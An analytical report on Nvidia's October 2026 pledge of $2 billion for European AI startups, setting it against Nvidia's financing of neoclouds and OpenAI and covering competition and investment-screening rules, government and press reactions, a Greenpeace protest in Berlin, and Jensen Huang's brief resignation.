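Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026 and $2 billion in Nebius in March, Dina reports. It also gives neoclouds support that the $99 billion doesn't include. It promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's computing capacity if no other customer wants it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia's web of AI bets*. Nvidia's filing shows that it had about $36 billion of agreements with AI cloud companies in July. Under these agreements, the cloud company buys Nvidia's machines and Nvidia promises to rent capacity on them, but the cloud company can take that capacity back whenever someone else offers a better price. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of its partners' data-centre rent in case they default. Such promises make it easier for these companies to borrow, since lenders know Nvidia will pay if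 other customers don't.

The largest guarantee benefits OpenAI. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of lease and power payments at a planned site in Ohio if OpenAI fails to make them. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Each generation of hardware there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

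Lenders became more nervous in October. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, another neocloud, fell by at least 30% during the month amid worries about tighter credit for AI projects, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Basu notes that neoclouds' bonds also fell sharply. When the price of a company's bonds falls, new lenders usually demand a higher interest rate. A neocloud borrowing $3 billion pays an extra $90 million a year if its rate rises by three percentage points, which equals a year's rent from about 3,400 GPUs at $3 an hour each.

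If neoclouds fail, Nvidia could lose sales just as its stakes in them lose value and its guarantees come due. In the October quarter, 41% of its revenue, or $47.5 billion, came from its "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" category, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The category also includes manufacturers and other businesses, so the neoclouds' share is smaller. Still, a 10% fall in the category's sales would reduce Nvidia's revenue by almost $5 billion a quarter.

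Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Hürriyet Daily News that not all demand is equally good. If Nvidia gives CoreWeave money to buy Nvidia's chips, he said, that sale is worth less than one to Microsoft, which serves OpenAI, whose business customers are willing to pay. It makes sense to judge the demand in any of these deals by whether the final customers pay out of their own earnings.

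The same criticism may apply to part of Huang's European total. Nebius is headquartered in Amsterdam, and in June 2025 Nvidia (2025) listed it among the companies that would install Blackwell systems for sovereign AI in Europe. If Huang's $8 billion includes the Nebius stake, a single neocloud received as much of that money as Nvidia promised to all of Europe in October.

### The October stakes against Nvidia's sales

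The October pledge is too small to noticeably affect Nvidia's revenue. If the whole $2 billion went to startups that spent it as in the first example, $400 million would reach Nvidia. Spread over two years, this would be $50 million a quarter, or 0.04% of Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion in the October quarter.

If all $2 billion returned to Nvidia as chip purchases within one quarter, which is practically impossible, it would add only 1.7% to revenue. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to secwatch.observer. That 3% is $3.9 billion, nearly twice the pledge.

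The investments could make more difference to Nvidia's sales in Europe, but its July filing gives no separate figure for the continent. Direct customers with head offices outside the United States, Taiwan and China brought in only $1.3 billion of revenue in the July quarter. That figure understates European demand, because Europeans often rent chips from American cloud companies or buy machines assembled by Taiwanese manufacturers.

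The startups also use GPUs differently from neoclouds. CoreWeave rents them out, so it depends on demand from other companies. Doctolib already sells subscriptions to doctors, and Agile Robots sells robots. If their customers pay for products that run on GPUs, the demand is real even though Nvidia owns shares in the companies. Younger companies such as Hiverge depend more on investors' money, but they are too small to create much demand.

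### Other reasons to buy the shares

If Nvidia isn't buying the October stakes mainly to lift its sales, it may want to learn from the startups. Butcher mentions that Nvidia recently began working with Ineffable Intelligence, a British company in which it already held shares, on infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. Nvidia can use such projects to find out what hardware a new method needs before many customers ask for it. But it doesn't have to own shares to do this, since it was already working with Riverlane before the October announcement.

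Early adoption of Nvidia's software is a stronger reason to invest. A startup that builds its product on CUDA will find it expensive to change supplier later, and a few of these startups may become very large. If one of the 14 eventually spent $1 billion a year on Nvidia's products, Nvidia would earn about $748 million of gross profit annually and recover its $2 billion in less than three years. That profit would be a return on the investment only if the startup would otherwise have bought another supplier's chips.

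Nvidia may also expect the shares it buys to rise. Gains on shares made up 17% of its pre-tax profit in the first half of its financial year, but they are less secure than revenue from chips. In July, short-term restrictions on selling applied to $36.9 billion of the listed shares it held. Shares in private companies are even harder to sell, and Nvidia adjusts their value when it observes a new price, such as in a later funding round. If Nvidia takes part in that round, its own money helps set the value of the shares it already holds.

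New government customers would be worth far more to Nvidia than any of these startups. Basu argues that Huang wants countries to buy their own AI infrastructure, which could support demand for chips while the neoclouds look shaky. Nvidia is also helping to build national AI industries in Saudi Arabia, South Korea, India, Malaysia and Africa. A government order for 10,000 GPUs at a hypothetical $50,000 each would bring in $500 million, more than the $400 million that Nvidia might get back from all the October stakes.

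Buying shares in local startups is a good way to win such a government's goodwill. Butcher points out that Prima Mente was among the first companies backed by Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, as was Ineffable Intelligence. The British government can present Nvidia's investment as a sign that it chose well, while Nvidia gets its technology into companies that taxpayers are helping to grow. Butcher is sarcastic about this arrangement, but his explanation fits the almost equal numbers of startups Nvidia chose in France, Britain and Germany.

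Nvidia also helps develop the European market without buying shares. In August 2026, two anonymous sources told CNBC that Nvidia had been introducing companies that hold its GPUs to Nordic data-centre operators with room for them, according to the investment site Insider Monkey's *Nvidia (NVDA) Plays Matchmaker to Drive Nordic AI Data Center Boom*. If this is right, some customers already have chips and mainly lack somewhere to run them, a problem that more money for startups wouldn't solve.

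Nvidia's main reasons for the October stakes as a whole are probably goodwill and early adoption of its software. It didn't need a very strong reason, because the pledge was small compared with what it returns to shareholders. In the October quarter it returned $28.1 billion through dividends and share purchases, 14 times the pledge. Michael Cusumano, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told Hürriyet Daily News that Nvidia was essentially becoming a bank and that investing in infrastructure tied to its own equipment was smart. He thought the alternatives were worse. For example, if Nvidia ran its own data centres, it would compete with its biggest customers and might provoke antitrust complaints.

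### Competition law

Competition authorities worry more about whether rivals can still sell to the companies Nvidia funds than about whether the demand is real. In June 2024 the French competition authority said that Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave raised concerns, as did the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission described a similar circular arrangement, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested in AI developers that then had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services.

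A requirement that a company use only Nvidia's chips would be a much greater concern than a small shareholding. Nvidia has such a requirement for the OpenAI site in Ohio, with limited exceptions. It has not published the terms of its October stakes, so a similar condition is possible, but nothing public suggests one.

European merger rules probably won't apply to the October deals. The European Commission reviews deals that give the buyer control of a company, and a minority stake without a board seat, like Nvidia's in Doctolib, normally doesn't give control. Britain and Germany can review smaller stakes if the buyer gains enough influence, although many startups are too small to meet the other conditions. Authorities could still examine restrictive contracts under the rules against abuse of a dominant position.

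### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia doesn't deny that it funds its customers. Dina reports that its finance chief, Colette Kress, calls the arrangement a flywheel, meaning a process that gathers momentum as each round helps the next. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, calls it overreaching. They describe much the same arrangement but disagree about whether customers outside it will pay enough to keep it going.

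In its commentary on the July quarter, Nvidia argued that AI companies face extraordinary demand, but that many lack the finances and credit record to expand fast enough to meet it. On this view, Nvidia uses its financial strength to support businesses that already have customers waiting. Huang similarly argues that ordinary startup funding can't support the leading AI developers, because they need tens of billions of dollars, whereas earlier startups could begin with millions.

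The current chip shortage helps Nvidia's case. Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Hürriyet Daily News that supply still limits the market and that demand should keep growing for another 12 to 18 months before starting to level off. If Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes, investing in one customer mostly changes who gets the chips and has little effect on how many it sells.

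But Nvidia also has to think about the years after the shortage. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer. At the October gross margin, products that cost $390 billion to make would sell for about $1.5 trillion. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements, but it still has a strong incentive to make sure customers can afford its chips several years from now. Carvão said nothing was intrinsically wrong with Nvidia helping its clients, but that close ties make it harder to judge how much of the demand will last.

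The $36 billion of agreements with AI cloud companies could provide some evidence of whether demand for Nvidia's chips is real. Nvidia's commitment shrinks when other customers use the capacity, which would suggest real demand, but also when Nvidia uses it for its own research, which wouldn't. Nvidia reports only the combined amount, so outsiders can't tell which is happening.

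## How the announcement was received and what followed

Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz welcomed Nvidia to their countries in October, but neither accepted everything Huang told them. Much of the warmest praise on the tour came from people who were about to receive money from Nvidia or already worked with the company. Huang resigned in November and returned as chief executive eleven days later.

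### Governments

Macron called the day of the Paris announcement "a new milestone" in a post on 13 October, quoted in RT's *马克龙会见黄仁勋* (2026). He wrote that France's cooperation with Nvidia had been speeding up since the Choose France summit, where the government courts foreign investors, and now covered startups, large industrial companies, computing infrastructure and research. He added that France and Nvidia both believed in AI that is open and safe and that serves national sovereignty.

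France's economy minister compared the AI revolution to the Gold Rush, Basu reports. The comparison is awkward for France, which hopes to be one of the miners, because the merchants who sold tools during the Gold Rush often did better than the miners.

Macron sounded quite different seven weeks later. On 1 December he told the news site Politico that Europe was "very, very dependent" on Nvidia because anyone who builds a data centre today needs its products, according to trend's *Macron warnt vor Abhängigkeit von Nvidia* (2026). He said that other companies supply comparable products, that Europe was beginning to diversify, and that diversifying was his strategy too.

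Between October and December, Macron probably changed his emphasis more than his policy. France's next large public supercomputer will use AMD's chips, and EuroHPC ordered it a year before Huang's tour. A government can reasonably accept investment from its main supplier while looking for a second one. But Macron's December remarks are closer to the critics' view that sovereign AI built on Nvidia's hardware leaves Europe dependent on the company, a concern his October post did not mention.

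Macron also said that AI companies should bear legal responsibility when their agents cause harm, but that individual executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman should not, according to Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat* (2026). Huang had argued on the tour that industry should develop safe technology first, with regulation to follow. The two positions are partly compatible, because liability leaves developers free to decide how to build an agent, although it makes them pay from the start for harm caused by a badly built one.

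Merz welcomed the announcement with a similar reservation. Two of his ministries signed a declaration with Nvidia while Huang was in Berlin, but on 19 October he still maintained that AI needs rules.

British politicians had their own reason to celebrate, since Nvidia had chosen at least one company, Prima Mente, that the government's Sovereign AI Fund already backed. On 15 October Butcher mocked the "breathless" social media posts about Huang's visit and linked to several, including one from the Mayor of London's account and one from Butcher's own. He also took Huang's support for Prince William's Earthshot Prize, which rewards environmental projects, as a further sign of how closely Nvidia was aligning itself with the British state, though it may just as well be ordinary philanthropy. The donated computing is a better example of that alignment, because it helps British researchers in a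 field where the government wants influence.

### Founders and business partners

Stanislas Niox-Château, who runs Doctolib, welcomed Nvidia's capital in October. He is well placed to know what his company needs, but his welcome is weak evidence that the investments are good for Europe as a whole, because a chief executive who has just agreed to take Nvidia's money is unlikely to criticise Huang. The views of founders whom Nvidia turned down, or who compete with the companies it chose, would be better evidence.

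Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst supported Huang's case on 21 October, calling compute the big bottleneck. Her firm led a 2024 funding round for Mistral that Nvidia joined, so both firms gain if European AI developers grow. She may still be right, since developers who rent GPUs complain of the same shortage.

At the Berlin keynote, Ola Källenius, the chief executive of Mercedes-Benz, praised the technology rather than the investments. McHugh reports him saying that autonomous driving, which Mercedes is developing with Nvidia, could bring deaths caused by human error "down to zero". Removing the human driver eliminates driver error by definition, so the claim leaves open how many deaths the system's own errors might cause.

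Most of the 150 or so sessions at the conference had a similar tone. In *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026*, Rißka (2026) wrote that their general message was that Europe is doing very well but should become a little more "crazy and open". Nvidia and its partners gave the sessions, so this message mainly reflects their own views. It also seems inconsistent with Huang's warning in Paris a week earlier that Europe had yet to get into the race.

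### The show and the press

Huang's most quotable remarks were his joke in Paris that he was "the biggest VC in Europe" and his exclamation in London, "I am giving you money!" Axios used the London line as an alternative headline for Basu's article.

Nvidia is under less pressure than a venture capital firm to sell its stakes, a difference the joke about venture capital obscures. A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money and has to return it within about ten years, so it needs its startups to be sold or listed on a stock exchange. Nvidia invests its own money, can wait as long as it likes and may earn something from chip sales in the meantime.

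The London line is more misleading, because Huang was announcing plans to buy shares, not to give money away. A founder who sells 10% of a company gives up 10% of whatever it is later worth. If the company is worth $100 million after the investment and eventually sells for $1 billion, Nvidia's $10 million becomes $100 million, assuming the company issues no more shares. That can be an excellent deal for both sides. The only large gift of the London stop was the computing for researchers, which Butcher stressed was "a donation, not cash".

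Some coverage emphasised sovereignty, the theme that governments preferred. On 14 October, Euronews' *France carves its own path in AI race with Nvidia’s help* (2026) presented the investments as part of France's push for it. Its summary said that Nvidia was betting almost $10 billion on Europe, a week before Huang gave that total in Berlin. Somebody had evidently already added the $2 billion to the $8 billion, which suggests that the Berlin figure contained no new money.

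Other journalists were more sceptical. On the first day, Dina compared the $2 billion with the $30 billion for OpenAI. Butcher told readers to take the sums circulating in London "with a large pinch of salt" and wrote that Nvidia was not acting out of noblesse oblige. He ended more kindly, saying that nobody would criticise Huang if his safety donation improved humanity's chances of survival.

The end of the Berlin keynote was less polished than the London event. Huang invited four Microducks, the small French robots, on stage and told them to sleep. One kept walking for a while before lying down, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林演讲风波* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. When he asked for somersaults, only two seemed to manage one. Another robot fell behind, tripped and got up while Huang told it to concentrate, and the audience laughed.

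Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe*, took the episode more seriously, as a sign of limits in how the robots move, understand instructions and carry them out reliably. This is partly fair. The trick probably wasn't very reliable yet, because if each robot could do a somersault nine times out of ten, two or fewer of the four would succeed only about 5% of the time. But a 25-centimetre robot made to entertain people is a poor guide to a machine that repeats one task in a factory, where engineers can keep the lighting, the floor and the position of every part constant.

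### The protest in Berlin

About 20 minutes into the keynote, while Huang was showing the Vera Rubin hardware, activists from Greenpeace Germany stood on chairs and held up a banner telling Nvidia to "clean up your dirty business". Greenpeace says the activists also projected the message onto the stage.

*Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one protester asked Huang what he was doing about Nvidia chips found in Russian drones. Huang told the security staff, "Give her a chance. Everybody has a chance to say something." As they led the protesters out, he said, "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote." McHugh adds that he promised "to talk to you later" and urged the staff not to be rough. He was courteous but didn't answer the question. Nvidia left the interruption out of its own live blog of the speech.

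The question about drones probably referred to an August statement by Ukraine's defence intelligence service, which said it had found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other machines, in a Russian S-71 cruise missile. The service did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly supplying the part.

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, but its Jetson modules are small, fairly cheap and widely available. A distributor may sell 50 of them to an electronics shop, which sells ten to a trading company abroad, which sends them to Russia. The distributor would know only about the sale to the shop. Greenpeace wants independent audits of all Nvidia's distributors, subsidiaries and outside vendors to make sure its products don't end up in military equipment or contribute to human rights abuses. Audits would help most if they covered the shop's records too. Investigators could also use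 the serial number of a captured part to trace its first buyer.

The drones made the headlines, but Greenpeace's statement is mostly about energy and does not mention Russia. Greenpeace demands that Nvidia invest substantially in new renewable power and extend its target of 100% renewable energy to its whole manufacturing supply chain by 2030. Nvidia's target covers only its own operations, but other companies make its chips, largely in Taiwan and South Korea, where power grids still rely heavily on coal and gas.

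Benjamin Stephan, a campaigner at Greenpeace International, accused Nvidia of "building an unchecked AI empire no one consented to". He said data centres were damaging water supplies and soil and raising electricity bills. Greenpeace also warned of a financial bubble, a concern similar to that of investors who worry about circular financing.

Greenpeace's Berlin protest was against Nvidia's business, not a response to the $2 billion. Its statement doesn't mention the European investments, and it had already protested at Nvidia's conference in San José in March, when it sent a truck with three billboards around the arena to warn Huang that his GPUs were overheating and "So is the planet". The Berlin protest is therefore not evidence of what Europeans thought of the startup deals.

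### Markets and Huang's eleven days away

Investors had little reason to react to the October pledge. The $2 billion was about 0.035% of Nvidia's $5.7 trillion market value, far less than the $57 billion that an ordinary 1% move in the share price adds or removes. Investors cared much more about whether demand for chips would last. Basu saw the Berlin keynote as a chance for Huang to reassure them by arguing that governments would buy AI infrastructure as a national necessity.

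Markets cared a lot about Huang himself. He resigned on 12 November, about three weeks after the speech. *trend* attributes the resignation to several affairs with women and also mentions an espionage affair around him.

That evening, Euronews' *Démission de Jensen Huang chez Nvidia* (2026) called the resignation a shock for AI but expected its impact to be limited. Nvidia's record results five days later are weak evidence for this view, because they covered a quarter that ended on 25 October, when Huang was still in charge.

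Influential people soon campaigned for his return. Silicon Valley has often defended its founders, but Boursorama's *Pourquoi la Silicon Valley a plaidé pour Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that here it was also defending an essential funder of the startups and data centres that buy Nvidia's chips. As with the founders' praise in October, some of the support came from people with money at stake.

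BFM Bourse's *Nvidia : Trump et Vance soutiennent le retour de Jensen Huang chez Nvidia* reports that President Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened personally in support of Jensen Huang's return over the weekend of 21 and 22 November because they wanted to strengthen American AI. Nvidia reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. The next day, Euronews' *Le retour de Jensen Huang à la tête de Nvidia* (2026) attributed a worldwide stock rally to his return.

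The resignation did not release Nvidia from any contract it had signed in Europe, because the company, not Huang, is buying the shares. A new chief executive could more easily have quietly dropped looser promises, such as Nvidia's support for the Franco-German research initiative, which had no published sum. Huang's return removed most of that risk. It also gave European governments a new reason to think about their dependence on Nvidia, their main supplier of AI chips, because the White House had helped decide who would run it.

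Macron declined to comment on the espionage allegations and called Huang's path impressive, according to trend. Hindustan Times reports that he saw no security threat to France from Huang and wanted the United States to clarify its concerns. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron veut diversifier les fournisseurs de semi-conducteurs en Europe* (2026) reports that he gave the same reassurance about Nvidia as a company. He probably refused to discuss the allegations but was willing to say they hadn't changed France's view of Nvidia.

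On 3 December, Euronews' *Nvidia : Jensen Huang va témoigner au Sénat américain* (2026) reported that Huang would testify publicly before the US Senate in an investigation into chips. If Congress responds with stricter tracking of chips after their sale, European buyers will probably have to accept that tracking too.

### The deals and projects in early December

On 28 October, Fernandez still described Nvidia's investment in Doctolib as a planned one. The closing dates for that deal and the other 12 named stakes are not yet known, nor are the start dates for the Stockholm hub and the British computing.

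Most of the stakes probably didn't need a regulator's approval. Besides competition law, the main hurdle is the screening of foreign investors, which governments use to protect sensitive technology. The usual thresholds for an American company buying into an unlisted business are:

- France: 25% of the voting rights, in sensitive fields.
- Britain: more than 25% of the shares or votes, in fields such as AI and quantum technology.
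- Germany: 20% of the votes in fields such as AI and robotics, and 10% in the most sensitive ones.

Nvidia is very unlikely to have reached the French threshold at Doctolib. At the April valuation of €3.6 billion, it would have to buy €1.2 billion of new shares to own a quarter of the enlarged company. That is about $1.4 billion, or roughly two-thirds of the October pledge.

It is less clear whether Nvidia's stakes in smaller companies would exceed 25%. Riverlane was worth a little over $400 million in 2024, and at that price about $135 million of new shares would have bought a quarter of it. Nvidia would need the British government's approval before going above 25%, and a deal closed without approval would be void. The initial review takes up to 30 working days, so the period for a notification accepted on 15 October would have ended in late November. Ministers can also examine a smaller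 stake if it gives the buyer material influence over the company.

Hugging Face is different because Nvidia agreed in September to take control of it. American law requires the companies to notify the antitrust authorities of a takeover this large and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing it. The European Commission may also review the deal, even if Hugging Face's revenue is below the normal EU thresholds. In 2024 it reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli software company, at Italy's request, and approved the deal that December. In February 2022 Nvidia gave up its attempt to buy Arm, the British chip designer, after regulators in the United States, Britain and the EU had all raised objections.

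The British computing needs no such approval, but researchers could still lose some of it if the programme starts late. If Nvidia's five years run from 14 October 2026 to the same date in 2031 regardless of when access begins, researchers would lose about $4.2 million of computing for each month of delay. If the period instead starts when the first researcher logs in, they would only have to wait longer. The clearest sign that the programme has started would be a list of projects with allocated GPU hours. For the Stockholm hub, it would be the names of the first startups to move in.
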